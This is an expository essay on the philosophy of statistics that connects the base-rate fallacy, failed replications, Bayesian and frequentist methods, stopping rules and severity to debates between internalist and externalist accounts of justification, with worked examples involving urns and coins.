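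But to know how far to trust the careful worker's verdict on a particular widget, one needs both the error probabilities and the share of widgets that are defective. She rejects about 3,994 widgets, and only 997 of those are defective. So when she concludes that a widget is defective, she is wrong three times out of four, even though her detector is excellent.

### Failed replications

Researchers who repeat published experiments in psychology and medicine often fail to get the original result. Many scientists call this a replication crisis and blame poor research. In 2005 John Ioannidis used arithmetic like that in the table to argue that most published research findings are false. *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy* (Bird 2021) argues that we should expect many failures even when the research is good, if most of the hypotheses scientists test are false.

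The base-rate fallacy is interpreting a test result without considering how common the thing it tests for is. Bird cites an experiment in which researchers told Harvard medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is 95% accurate. Almost half the students said that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the disease. The right answer is about 2%. Scientists make the same mistake if they expect 95% of positive results at the 5% significance level to be true.

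The replication rates vary widely:

- Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 studies in cancer research and related fields over ten years, and succeeded with six (11%).
- Ioannidis looked at 45 highly cited clinical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later studies that were larger or better controlled contradicted 16% of them, found smaller effects for another 16%, and replicated 44%. The rest went largely unchallenged.
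- The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported positive results, but only 36% of the replications did.
- Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large on average. They found an effect in the original direction in 13 (62%), and the effects were about half as large as in the original studies.

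Bird's explanation fits some of these figures better than others. If researchers repeated all 125 positive studies from the first field in the table with 90% power, about 72 of the true hypotheses and two of the false ones would pass again, a replication rate of 59%. That is close to what Camerer and colleagues found. The same calculation for the third field gives 31%, which is nearer to the Open Science Collaboration's result. If the studies had 80% power, Amgen's 11% would mean that only about one in 200 of the original hypotheses was true. That seems too few, so unless Amgen's scientists had a much stricter standard of success, either the original studies or the replications probably had other faults. Bird accepts that other things also cause failed replications, including low power and selective analysis.

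These calculations show only that low base rates could explain the failures. Bird points out that it would be circular to estimate the base rate from replications and then use it to explain why replications fail. He therefore looks at where hypotheses come from. Physicists had good reason to expect the Higgs boson, because it was part of an extremely well-confirmed theory. The Alzheimer's drug bapineuzumab was based on a disputed theory of the disease, and some psychologists have tested whether people are more creative when they literally sit outside a box. This is good evidence that base rates differ between fields, but it doesn't give a figure for any of them. Bird also cites an estimate by Johnson and colleagues that about 10% of the hypotheses tested in psychology are true, but they derived it from the Open Science Collaboration's replications, so it can't provide independent support.

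A field's base rate can also change. Researchers who proposed that powerful poses make people feel powerful relied partly on an earlier finding that smiling increases enjoyment, which later failed to replicate. If scientists model new hypotheses on false positives, more of those hypotheses will be false, and the same test will become less reliable in that field.

Bird's main remedy is a stricter significance level. In the first field, a level of 0.5% would reduce the false positives from 45 to four or five, and about 95% of positive results would be true. Researchers would need larger samples to keep the power at 80%. Raising the power to 100% and leaving the level at 5% would help much less, since only 69% of positive results would be true. Particle physicists already use a far stricter level, and announce a discovery only when the result would occur about once in three million tests if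 there were no effect. They need this level because they search huge amounts of data for unexpected patterns, most of which are due to chance.

In the letter *Failed replications only to be expected*, Bird says that a failed replication may be bad luck. If Bird is right, many researchers whose results failed to replicate did nothing wrong. Reliabilists who measure reliability within a field could still say that the original researchers' beliefs were unjustified. Internalists would ask what those researchers knew about how often hypotheses like theirs turn out to be true. The two sides should agree more about a psychologist today who has read about the replication projects. She has an undercutting defeater for a single positive result in her field, unless she has reason to think her own hypothesis was more likely to be true than most.

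### Is inference to the best explanation one method?

Significance tests at least have a definite level and power. It is harder to say what the method is when scientists choose between theories. They often use inference to the best explanation, accepting the hypothesis that best explains the data. Many scientific realists, who think that successful theories are approximately true, defend this kind of inference as reliable. Newman (2009), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, argues that the claim has no definite meaning:

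1. Scientists have used several types of inference to the best explanation, because they have had different standards for what makes an explanation best.
2. These types differ in how reliable they are, and the reliability of each varies between fields and periods.
3. A single inference usually belongs to several types at once.
4. So there is no single answer to how reliable the inference is.

One standard is that a good explanation describes a mechanism. The kinetic theory of gases meets it, but so does Descartes's theory that vortices move the planets. Another is that a good explanation unifies different phenomena. Darwin's theory did this, but so did the theory of phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to explain burning, breathing and the smelting of metals. Even surprising predictions can mislead. Fresnel's wave theory of light correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round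 object's shadow, yet physicists later gave up its account of what light is, though realists reply that the theory was approximately true. Newton's mechanics illustrates the third step, since scientists could have preferred it for its account of causes, its unity, its simplicity or its fruitfulness.

Stathis Psillos responds that these are all versions of one general method. Scientists use their background knowledge to decide which explanations are good enough to consider, then rank those by features such as completeness and unity. This gives realists a single type, but it may be too broad, as "a quick glance" is. It covers both a geologist explaining a layer of ash and a physicist speculating about the origin of the universe, and we have little reason to expect the two to be right equally often.

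Newman's examples show that each standard has sometimes led scientists to false theories, but not how often, so they can't establish a truth ratio for any standard. That ratio would also depend on how often scientists consider the true explanation at all, which is a base rate like the share of true hypotheses in the table. If scientists in some field rarely think of the true explanation, they will usually choose a false one, however well they rank the candidates. Realists would therefore do better to defend particular kinds of explanatory inference in particular fields, much as chemists validate an assay for a stated range of conditions.

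## Are statistical methods judged from the researcher's standpoint or by how they perform?

Chemists validate an assay by running it on samples whose contents they already know. Statisticians more often assess a test by assuming something about how the data arise and calculating how often the test would then give the wrong result. This error rate measures reliability, which suggests externalism. But the calculation depends on the researcher's assumptions, which may be false, and some philosophers think this brings statistics closer to internalism.

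### Two schools of statistics

The two main schools of statistics interpret probability differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains. Bayesians use probabilities to represent *credences*, or degrees of belief. Classical statisticians, often called frequentists, use them to represent chances, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. Frequentists assign probabilities to data but not to hypotheses, because a hypothesis is either true or false.

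Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of the marbles in an urn are red. She draws one, notes its colour and puts it back, and an assistant stirs the urn. She does this five times and never draws a red one.

If she is a Bayesian, she starts with a *prior*, which is her credence in a hypothesis before she sees the data, and calculates a *posterior*, which is her credence afterwards:

posterior = prior × likelihood / overall probability of the data.

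The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Suppose she is sure that the urn is either half red or one-tenth red. The probability of five draws without a red is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if the urn is half red, and 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if it is one-tenth red. Her credence that the urn is half red falls to 5% if it began at 50%, but only to 84% if it began at 99%.

If she is a frequentist in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, she chooses a rule for rejecting a hypothesis before she draws anything. The hypothesis she tests is like "the drug does nothing" in a drug trial, so the significance level limits the probability of rejecting it if it is true, and the power is the probability of rejecting it if it is false. For example, if her rule is to reject "the urn is half red" when she draws no reds in five, she will wrongly reject it for about 3% of half-red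 urns. This figure isn't the probability that the urn in front of her is half red. (The two schools also disagree about whether it matters how she decided when to stop drawing.)

### Otsuka's comparison

In *Why does statistics matter to philosophy?*, Otsuka (2021) argues that Bayesian statistics fits an internalist idea of justification and classical statistics fits an externalist one. Otsuka (2023) sets out the comparison at book length in *Thinking About Statistics*.

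A Bayesian's posterior follows mathematically from her prior, the likelihoods and the data. She can state all of these as her reasons, which internalists think a justified believer should be able to do. But her posterior is only as well justified as these premises, so she also needs to justify her prior, and then whatever she bases it on. Otsuka compares this to the regress that leads some internalists to look for beliefs that need no support. Some Bayesians try to stop the regress by starting with a prior that favours no hypothesis. But a patient who thinks she is 50% likely to have a rare disease, merely because she doesn't know, will take a positive test far too seriously. Others base the prior on earlier data, such as how common the disease is. That works better, but the Bayesian then has to explain why she may take those data for granted.

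Otsuka compares a classical test to a medical instrument. We trust an instrument that rarely gives false positives or false negatives, even if the doctor using it can't explain how it works. In the same way, a test with low error probabilities justifies the conclusions researchers reach with it. Otsuka thinks this attitude has contributed to the replication crisis. Researchers enter data into a software package and publish any result that passes the test, without examining the assumptions behind the error probabilities. He concludes that researchers shouldn't treat those assumptions as wholly external. But reliabilists can explain the problem without conceding anything to internalism, since people who never check a test's assumptions will often use it where those assumptions are false.

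In 1981, Robert Nozick compared knowledge to a good statistical test. On his theory, someone who knows a claim would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Neither condition requires the person to have reasons for the belief. The first condition resembles a low significance level, which means the test rarely rejects a true hypothesis, and the second resembles high power, which means it usually rejects a false one.

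Neyman would have resisted the comparison with justified belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he regarded tests as rules of behaviour and denied that they bear on whether a hypothesis is believable. Getting from a rule that seldom errs to a justified belief requires a further principle, which reliabilism supplies. In his response to the book, Elliott Sober calls Otsuka's mapping useful but says it doesn't cover everything of interest in the book, such as the discussion of causal inference.

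### Which possible worlds count?

Lin (2024), in *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, argues that classical statistics can be internalist after all. The argument depends on the textbook definition of a significance level, which refers to a set of possible worlds called the *parameter space*, written Θ. In the urn example, each world θ has a certain share of red marbles, and this determines how probable every series of draws is. A test of a hypothesis H has significance level α if

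P_θ(the test rejects H) ≤ α for every world θ in Θ where H is true.

Let H be the hypothesis that at least half the marbles are red, and suppose the researcher rejects H if she draws no reds. If the draws are independent and the share of reds is θ, the probability of drawing no reds in *n* draws is (1 − θ)ⁿ. When H is true, this probability is highest if exactly half the marbles are red, which makes it (1/2)ⁿ. The test needs five draws to meet the usual 5% level, because this maximum is 1/32, or about 3.1%, with five draws and 1/16, or 6.25%, with four.

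These figures depend on what else the researcher assumes. If she takes it for granted that the urn holds exactly three marbles, H is true only if two or three of them are red. The highest error probability with four draws is then (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%, and four draws are enough. A test therefore has a significance level only relative to a parameter space. Lin argues from this as follows:

1. A significance level limits a test's error probability in every world in the parameter space where the hypothesis is true.
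2. The parameter space can consist of the worlds where the researcher's background assumptions hold.
3. What she assumes, and what follows from it, are internal to her.
4. So whether a test has a low significance level can be an internal matter.

Lin calls the view *internalist reliabilism* because its standard still concerns reliability, limiting how often the test errs in each world. On Lin's account, informal definitions have misled people. If we say that a test has a low significance level when it *would* rarely reject H if H *were* true, we naturally consider only the nearest world where H is true. If the urn is 70% red, that is the actual world, and the probability of error with five draws is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the urn is 30% red, the nearest such world is presumably one where half the marbles are red, and the probability is 3.1%. The test's level would then depend on the urn's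 unknown contents, which are external.

Access internalists may object to the third step. Many researchers couldn't derive a test's error probabilities from their own assumptions, so access internalists may say that the probabilities are not yet internal to those researchers. Internalism as a claim about duplicates doesn't face this problem, because two people who make the same assumptions can't differ in what follows mathematically from them.

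### A researcher who wrongly assumes independence

According to Lin, the parameter space could contain only the actual world, every world compatible with what the researcher knows, or every world where her assumptions hold. To see how these options differ, suppose the assistant secretly never stirs the urn. Each marble goes back on top and the researcher draws it again, so all five draws show the colour of the first. The probability of drawing no reds is then 1 − θ however often she draws. If exactly half the marbles are red, it is 1/2 rather than the 1/32 that independent draws would give. She has every reason to trust the assistant and assumes that the draws are independent.

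If the space contains only the actual world, whether the test meets the 5% level depends on the urn. It fails if half the marbles are red but passes if 96 of the 100 are, since the error probability is then 4%. If fewer than half are red, the space contains no world where H is true, so every test meets the 5% level, even one that rejects H whatever she draws, which also has the greatest possible power. This reading can therefore make a method justified merely because its verdict is true. Lin finds the reading implausible for a different reason: a standard textbook by George Casella and Roger Berger contains no example with only one world in the space. An externalist would do better to hold the actual way of drawing fixed and let the share of reds vary. The highest error probability is then 1/2, so the test fails whatever the urn contains.

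The second reading is also externalist. The researcher can't know that the draws are independent, because they aren't. So unless something else she knows rules out an unstirred urn that is half red, her space includes one, and the test fails. An internal duplicate whose assistant does stir the urn may know that her draws are independent, and if she does, her test passes. This fits Williamson's view that evidence is knowledge, but the standard may be too strict for research. For example, statisticians often assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve, and hardly anyone knows this to be exactly true.

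On the third reading, the draws are independent in every world in the space. The highest error probability is 1/32, so the test passes, including for the duplicate. An internalist would reach this verdict, just as they would judge the two laboratory teams equally justified.

A problem with the third reading is that a researcher can make a test look good by assuming more. If she assumes that fewer than half the marbles are red, rejecting H whatever she draws again meets every standard. Goldman's proposal to measure reliability in normal worlds had a similar defect, since it relied on general beliefs that might be crazy. Lin acknowledges that the account still has to explain what justifies background assumptions, and suggests that the answer may depend on the context of inquiry.

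Until it does, internalist reliabilism is best understood as a theory of methods, not of beliefs. The researcher can use it to judge that her test is good given her assumptions, just as Goldman called reasoning conditionally reliable when it usually leads from true beliefs to true ones. Whether she is justified in believing the test's result also depends on whether she is justified in assuming independence, and internalists and externalists can disagree about that just as they disagree about the arsenic. Lin would probably not object, since the paper is about justifying inference methods, and Lin thinks internalist and externalist justification are both valuable.

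Lin (2024), in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, a reply to Otsuka's book, adds that the parameter space can represent the assumptions that a group of scientists share. This is attractive for research because colleagues can't settle whether a test is justified by consulting the actual world directly, but they can write down their shared assumptions and check what follows.

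### The highest achievable standard

A low significance level is only a minimum requirement. A test that never rejects any hypothesis will never reject a true one, but it is useless. Lin therefore proposes the stronger norm that a method is justified only if it meets the highest standard of reliability achievable for the problem.

The urn test does well by this norm. Five draws can produce 32 different series. If the urn is half red, each series has a probability of 1/32, so a test that keeps the probability of wrongly rejecting H below 5% can reject H on at most one of them. When fewer than half the marbles are red, five non-reds are more probable than any other series. Rejecting H on that series therefore gives the researcher the best chance of detecting that H is false, whatever the exact share of reds. Statisticians call such a test *uniformly most powerful*. With four draws there are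 only 16 series, each with a probability of 6.25% if the urn is half red, so the only test that stays below 5% is one that never rejects H.

Now suppose she tests the hypothesis that *exactly* half the marbles are red. She can again reject it on only one series of five. Five non-reds is the best choice if reds are rare and five reds if they are common, so no test is best in every world where the hypothesis is false. Statisticians then settle for the most powerful unbiased test. A test is biased if, in some world where the hypothesis is false, the probability of rejecting it is below the significance level. With six draws, for example, she could reject the hypothesis on either six reds or six non-reds. Her error probability would be 2/64, or about 3.1%, and she would be more likely than that to reject the hypothesis whenever the share isn't exactly half.

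Lin finds the same pattern in estimation. A researcher estimating an average would like to know in advance how many measurements will probably bring her within a given distance of the truth. If she has no idea how much the measurements vary, no number is large enough in every world she considers possible. She has to settle for a method that would eventually get close in each world, without knowing how many measurements that would take.

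Lin admits that statisticians don't state this norm and that it is only a first approximation. There may be no single correct ranking of standards, and some statisticians dispute whether lack of bias matters. But the norm describes textbook practice well, and it explains how statisticians can demand more of a test in one problem than in another without being arbitrary.

It also makes the researcher's assumptions matter more. If she assumes an upper limit on how much her measurements vary, she can work out in advance how many she needs and meet the higher standard. But the assumption doesn't make her method any more reliable in the actual world. Lin's norm therefore gives sensible advice only after she has decided on other grounds what she may assume.

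### Reliable degrees of belief

Most reliabilists write about beliefs that are either true or false, so their theories don't apply directly to Bayesian credences. Tang points out in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that a 70% credence that it will rain isn't true or false, so a process that produces credences has no truth ratio.

A natural replacement is to measure how close credences come to the truth. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between a credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Dunn (2014), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argues that it gives the wrong results for justification:

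- Whenever a bird watcher sees a blue patch in a tree, she becomes 95% confident that it is a blue jay, and 95% of the time it is.
- Whenever she sees a red patch, she becomes 70% confident that it is a cardinal. Some red patches are berries, and 70% are cardinals.
- A second watcher becomes only 60% confident when he sees a blue patch, although 95% of those patches are blue jays.

Her credence about the cardinal seems better justified than his about the blue jay, because 70% is exactly what a red patch supports and he is far too cautious. But his average Brier score is 0.17 and hers for cardinals is 0.21, so he counts as more reliable by that measure. He does better only because blue patches indicate blue jays better than red patches indicate cardinals.

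Dunn proposes measuring *calibration* instead, an idea he credits to Frank Ramsey. A process is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a credence of 70% are true, and likewise for other credences. Both of the first watcher's processes are perfectly calibrated and the second watcher's isn't, which is the right result.

Calibration on its own is too easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives rain a credence of 30% every morning without looking at the sky is perfectly calibrated. Tang develops Alston's idea that a justified belief needs a ground that indicates its truth, and assesses a credence by the ground on which the person bases it. Richard Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* (2017) combines this approach with process reliabilism. It requires, roughly, that a credence match the objective probability of the claim given the most inclusive grounds the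 person has. If someone draws a white ball with the number 73 on it from an urn where half the balls are white, she can't ignore the colour and give a credence of 50% that the ball is white. Pettigrew argues that all three accounts, correctly understood, count the same credences as justified and differ only in how they explain why those credences are justified.

All of these theories are externalist. If the bird watcher walks into a wood with many more berries, her credence of 70% may no longer be justified, even if she hasn't noticed the berries. *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence* (Zhao 2022) argues that Tang's account also does not properly explain degrees of justification. Zhao revises the account by drawing more on Alston's theory, so that a person's own perspective can defeat her justification.

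### Clifton's statistical reliabilism

A researcher who doesn't know the objective probabilities can't use them to choose her credences. Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, therefore replaces the unknown true distribution with a class of candidate models. On this account, a set of credences is justified if it comes from the process that performs best across those models. The justification is relative to the models, to the processes the researcher compares, and to how she measures reliability. She might choose the process with the smallest expected error in the worst case, for example, or the one with the smallest average error over all the models. (A significance level is also a worst-case figure.)

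Clifton uses this account to explain when researchers should use priors. Bayesians often obtain a prior by asking an expert, and Clifton treats the expert's answer as the output of a process that may be more or less reliable. Suppose a chemist measures a concentration four times, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1. The average of her measurements has an expected squared error of 1/4. She can also combine that average with an expert's guess, giving each a weight of one half. If the expert's errors are independent of hers, the expected squared error becomes

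(1/2)² × 1/4 + (1/2)² × *r* = 1/16 + *r*/4,

where *r* is the expected squared error of the expert's guesses. If these are typically off by half a unit, *r* is 1/4 and the combined estimate has an error of 1/8, half that of the data alone. If they are typically off by two units, *r* is 4 and the error is more than four times as large as with the data alone. She should use the prior only if *r* is below 3/4.

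This is a better reason for using a prior than its being someone's honest opinion. It explains why statisticians train experts before asking for their priors, and why they sometimes refuse to use a prior. But whether an expert's guesses are usually off by half a unit or by two units is an external fact, and the chemist may have little evidence about it.

Tang objects that, under this kind of comparative standard, a person whose only available process is very unreliable would count as perfectly justified. Clifton replies that it hardly matters whether we call the only available credence "perfectly justified", and that a rational person would look for a better process. Looking for a better process is good advice, but it doesn't answer the objection. If the best available process is bad, a reliabilist should be able to conclude that nobody yet has a justified credence on the matter. Lin's norm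 faces the same objection, so Lin also needs a minimum standard.

Clifton also gives researchers a way to approach the generality problem. Suppose two friends have been identifying flowers, half in bright light and half in dim light, and want to know whose judgement to trust about the next flower, which is in dim light. They could compare their records for dim light only, which are more relevant, or for all the flowers, which give them twice as much data. Statistical methods for balancing relevance against the amount of data help the friends estimate who is more reliable in dim light, but they don't determine which type of process matters for justification. Clifton also doesn't explain how researchers should choose their class of models, although the account allows them to check the models against the data and revise them.

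### How much of the comparison survives?

Clifton's account shows that someone can use Bayesian methods for externalist reasons. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, defends a more thorough combination of Bayesianism and externalism. Philosophers have mostly defended Bayesian rules from the believer's own standpoint, although the mathematics doesn't require it. One well-known argument is that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and that she could work this out by reasoning alone.

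It also makes it hard to say which priors are reasonable. Beddor imagines Ira, who is certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese. His credences are consistent with one another, and updating never makes him less certain, so he satisfies the basic Bayesian rules. A rule against certainty about such claims would still let him be 99% confident. If a rule required him to spread his credence evenly over every possibility, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future, he might learn nothing from experience. Beddor proposes instead that priors are justified if they are reliably accurate across relevantly similar situations. He recognises that this proposal needs some reply to the new evil demon problem, because a victim of the demon could have the same priors as we do. He also objects that the theories of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew let people break Bayesian rules and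 still have fully justified credences.

Otsuka's comparison therefore holds for how each school is usually defended. Bayesians typically ask what a person should conclude from her own starting point, and frequentists ask how often a procedure would mislead people. But the comparison doesn't hold for the methods themselves, since Beddor's Bayesian is an externalist and Lin's frequentist is an internalist.

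The unstirred urn is also a problem for both schools. The Bayesian whose credence that the urn is half red fell from 50% to 5% assumed that her draws were independent. If every draw repeats the first, the probability of five non-reds is 50% in a half-red urn and 90% in one that is one-tenth red, so her credence should have fallen only to about 36%. An internalist can say that 5% is the right credence if she reasonably trusts the assistant. An externalist can say that 5% is far too low, because the data are weaker evidence against a half-red urn than she thinks. They can disagree in the same way about a frequentist at this urn.

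## Do the same data support the same conclusion however they were collected?

The researcher at the urn decided in advance to make five draws. If she had decided instead to keep drawing until the results suited her, she might have stopped after the same five marbles. Frequentists generally think her draws would then have been weaker evidence, while most Bayesians think they would have been just as good. They disagree about the importance of her *stopping rule*, her rule for when to stop collecting data.

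### Nine heads and three tails

The usual example comes from Lindley and Phillips (1976), *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*. A researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. She tests the hypothesis that the coin is fair against the alternative that it favours heads. She calculates a *p-value*, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as favourable to the alternative as hers, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%.

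If she planned to toss the coin 12 times, the results at least as favourable are nine, ten, eleven and twelve heads. Of the 4,096 possible series of 12 tosses, 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 have that many heads, so

p = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073.

If she planned to stop at the third tail, the results at least as favourable are those with nine or more heads before that tail. She gets such a result whenever her first 11 tosses include no more than two tails. This is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible series, so

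p = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033.

She therefore rejects the hypothesis if she planned to stop at the third tail, but not if she planned to toss the coin 12 times, even though the sequence of heads and tails is the same in both cases.

If θ is the coin's chance of landing heads, the likelihood is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the 12-toss plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the third-tail plan. (Nine heads and three tails can come in 220 orders, 55 of which end in a tail.) The first likelihood is four times the second, whatever θ is. According to the *likelihood principle*, results whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor are equally good evidence about θ, so her plan is irrelevant.

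Bayesians accept this because they divide the likelihood by the overall probability of the data, which contains the same factor, so the factor cancels out. Suppose the researcher starts out 50% confident that the coin is fair and 50% confident that it is biased to land heads three times in four. Her data are 4.8 times as probable if the coin is biased, so her credence that it is biased should rise to 83% under either plan.

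In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two principles that many frequentists accept. One is that features of the data irrelevant to θ, such as the order of independent tosses, don't affect the evidence. The other, the conditionality principle, is that if a researcher picks one of two experiments at random, only the experiment she carries out matters to the evidence. In *Rejoinder* (2014), Deborah Mayo, a leading philosophical defender of error probabilities, disputes the proof. In *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (2023), Fletcher accepts the proof but rejects the conditionality principle. If a second coin had decided which plan to follow, the probability of nine or more heads from a fair coin would have been the average for the two plans, about 5.3%. Fletcher thinks such differences in reliability can affect evidence. His position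 is consistent, but it implies that a coin that had nothing to do with the experiment can change what the tosses show.

### Sampling until the data agree

The strongest reason to care about stopping rules is that a researcher can use one to get the result she wants. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every observation, and stops only when the result is significant, is sure to reject a true hypothesis eventually. At a meeting in 1959, whose proceedings appeared as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Peter Armitage objected that Bayesians who ignore stopping rules will be misled in the same way.

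Leonard Savage replied with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Suppose someone keeps drawing, with replacement, until the data favour "mostly red" over "mostly black" by a factor of more than ten. Each red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio by three and each black ball divides it by three, so he needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the probability of ever getting there is 1/27. More generally, when two hypotheses each fix the probabilities of the data exactly, the chance of ever reaching a ratio of ten in favour of the false one is at most one in ten.

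Savage's limit offers little protection against weak evidence, as one of Fletcher's examples shows. Suppose either 50% or 60% of a population of fruit flies have white eyes. A biologist catches flies one at a time and stops as soon as the data favour 60% or she has caught seven. If the truth is 50%, her data will favour 60% about 73% of the time, compared with 50% of the time if she always caught seven. Fletcher appeals to reliabilism to argue that such differences should affect how much the data confirm a hypothesis.

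But a Bayesian can point out that these data never favour 60% by a factor of more than 1.2. If the biologist began undecided, her credence in the false hypothesis would never exceed 55%, so she is often misled, but only slightly. This is a good answer if she reports how strong her evidence is, but if she reports only that the data favoured 60%, her readers need to know how she decided to stop.

Another reason stopping rules seem important, according to Steele, is that a researcher's choice of rule may reveal what she already believes. Fletcher replies that this changes the subject, because the dispute is about rules that don't reveal the researcher's beliefs. An eager experimenter might also keep sampling because he knows the effect is real, so it isn't clear that learning his rule should make us more suspicious.

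George Barnard, who had persuaded Savage that stopping rules don't matter, had narrowed his view by 1959. He still thought they were irrelevant when researchers compare precisely stated hypotheses. But he thought we should consider how long it took to get a result when researchers test a single hypothesis without a definite alternative, as when they keep testing for extrasensory perception until they get a one-in-ten-thousand result.

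Some frequentists now use methods that let researchers stop whenever they like. Evans describes *e-values*, which are numbers calculated from the data that average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A researcher can multiply the e-values from successive independent batches of data and reject the hypothesis if the product reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%, whatever her stopping rule. The ratio of 4.8 in the coin example is an e-value against fairness, but well short of 20. A researcher who wants the freedom to stop at any time may therefore need a good deal more data.

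### Is the plan internal?

In 1952 Barnard told Savage that the design of an experiment is what the experimenter intends, which is "locked up inside his head" and so unavailable to anyone judging the result. Savage repeated the argument in 1959 but said he had never been comfortable with it. Mayo replies on her blog, Error Statistics, that talk of "intentions" really refers to error probabilities. Frequentists care about the plan because it affects how often the experiment would mislead people.

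The dispute between Bayesians and frequentists is not the same as the one between internalists and externalists, even though Bayesians consider the evidence in hand and frequentists consider the reliability of the method. A plan is a mental state, so two researchers with the same tosses and different plans are not internal duplicates, and internalism doesn't imply that they are equally justified. A mentalist could count the plan among the things that justify a researcher's conclusion.

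To test internalism, we need researchers who have the same plan. Suppose two people each program a machine to toss a coin 12 times. One machine has a fault that makes it stop at the third tail, but both machines happen to produce the same 12 results. The researchers are internal duplicates, although their data came from different stopping rules. The table shows whether this difference affects justification on four views.

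| View | Researchers with different plans | Same plan, but one faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| Internalist Bayesian | No | No |
| Externalist Bayesian | No | No |
| Internalist frequentist | Yes | No |
| Externalist frequentist | Yes | Yes |

An externalist Bayesian could be someone like Beddor, and an internalist frequentist someone like Lin. So whether the stopping rule bears on the evidence at all is a separate question from whether anything outside the researcher's mind can affect her justification.

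A researcher may not know which procedure she followed. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, discusses an example from Mayo and David Cox. Someone plans to relate two quantities by a straight line, but after seeing the data she uses their logarithms. Her p-value needs no adjustment if she switched because the logarithms lie closer to a line, but it needs one if she tried both and chose the version with the smaller p-value. The logarithms may both lie closer to a line and give a smaller p-value. Whether to adjust then depends on why she chose them, which she may be unable to tell by reflection. If so, access internalists would have to exclude her reason from what justifies her conclusion, even though it is a fact about her mind.

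In *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (2025; QRPs are questionable research practices), Mayo argues that what a researcher might have done doesn't weaken the inference she actually made, though it may be a reason to check her future work more strictly. This distinction is hard to apply, because someone who would have kept tossing until her p-value fell below 5% was following a stopping rule, even if her first batch was enough.

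### Severity

Mayo's own theory of evidence relies on how *severely* a test has probed a claim. As Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested*, explain it, a claim passes a severe test when

1. the data accord with the claim; and
2. if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that accord less well with it.

In their everyday example, a wrestler returns from a month abroad and wants to know whether she has gained less than five pounds. Her jeans still fit, but they might well fit even if she had gained more. Weighing herself is a more severe test, and using a second set of scales makes the test more severe still.

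In the coin example, we can calculate how severely nine heads and three tails test various claims about θ. For the claim that θ is above 0.6, the severity is the probability of getting fewer than nine heads if θ is exactly 0.6, the value at which it is hardest to detect that the claim is false.

| Claim | Severity if she planned 12 tosses | Severity if she planned to stop at the third tail |
|---|---|---|
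| θ is above 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| θ is above 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| θ is above 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The tosses are fairly good evidence that the coin favours heads, but poor evidence that it favours them strongly. A significance test tests only whether the coin is fair, so reporting severity for several claims is an improvement. But severity isn't the probability that a claim is true, and if nearly all coins are fair, this one may still be fair despite the tosses.

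Severity, like a significance level, is internal when we calculate it from the researcher's assumptions, as the table does by treating the tosses as independent. It sounds externalist when Gardiner and Zaharatos classify it as a *sensitivity* condition, like Nozick's requirement that a person would not believe a claim if it were false.

Mayo (2025) also criticises researchers who use Bayes factors as tests. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio like the 4.8 above, and researchers often describe the evidence as "strong" when the ratio passes a threshold. Both sides agree that stopping data collection when the data look good changes the test's error rate but leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. They disagree about whether a measure of evidence should reflect that error rate.

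### Flexible analysis

Choosing when to stop collecting data is only one way researchers can make a false hypothesis pass a statistical test. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the students' fathers' ages, they found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040. A song can't change when someone was born, and they got this result by making convenient choices as they collected and analysed the data.

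They also used computer simulations to measure how much such choices matter. In the basic design, they compared two groups of 20 drawn from the same distribution, so every positive result was false. They simulated 15,000 samples for each practice, and counted a false positive if any of the permitted analyses passed at the 5% level:

- Testing two related outcomes and their average gave false positives 9.5% of the time.
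- Adding ten people to each group if the first test failed gave 7.7%.
- Choosing whether and how to take gender into account gave 11.7%.
- Running three conditions and choosing which to report gave 12.6%.
- Doing all of these gave 60.7%.

Checking more often raises the false positive rate further. A researcher who starts with ten people per group, tests after each addition to both groups, and gives up at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time.

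These are error probabilities for researchers who follow particular practices, not estimates of how many published findings are false. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) says the article led many psychologists to suspect that most of their literature could be false. To reach that conclusion, one would also need to know how common the practices are and how many of the tested hypotheses are true.

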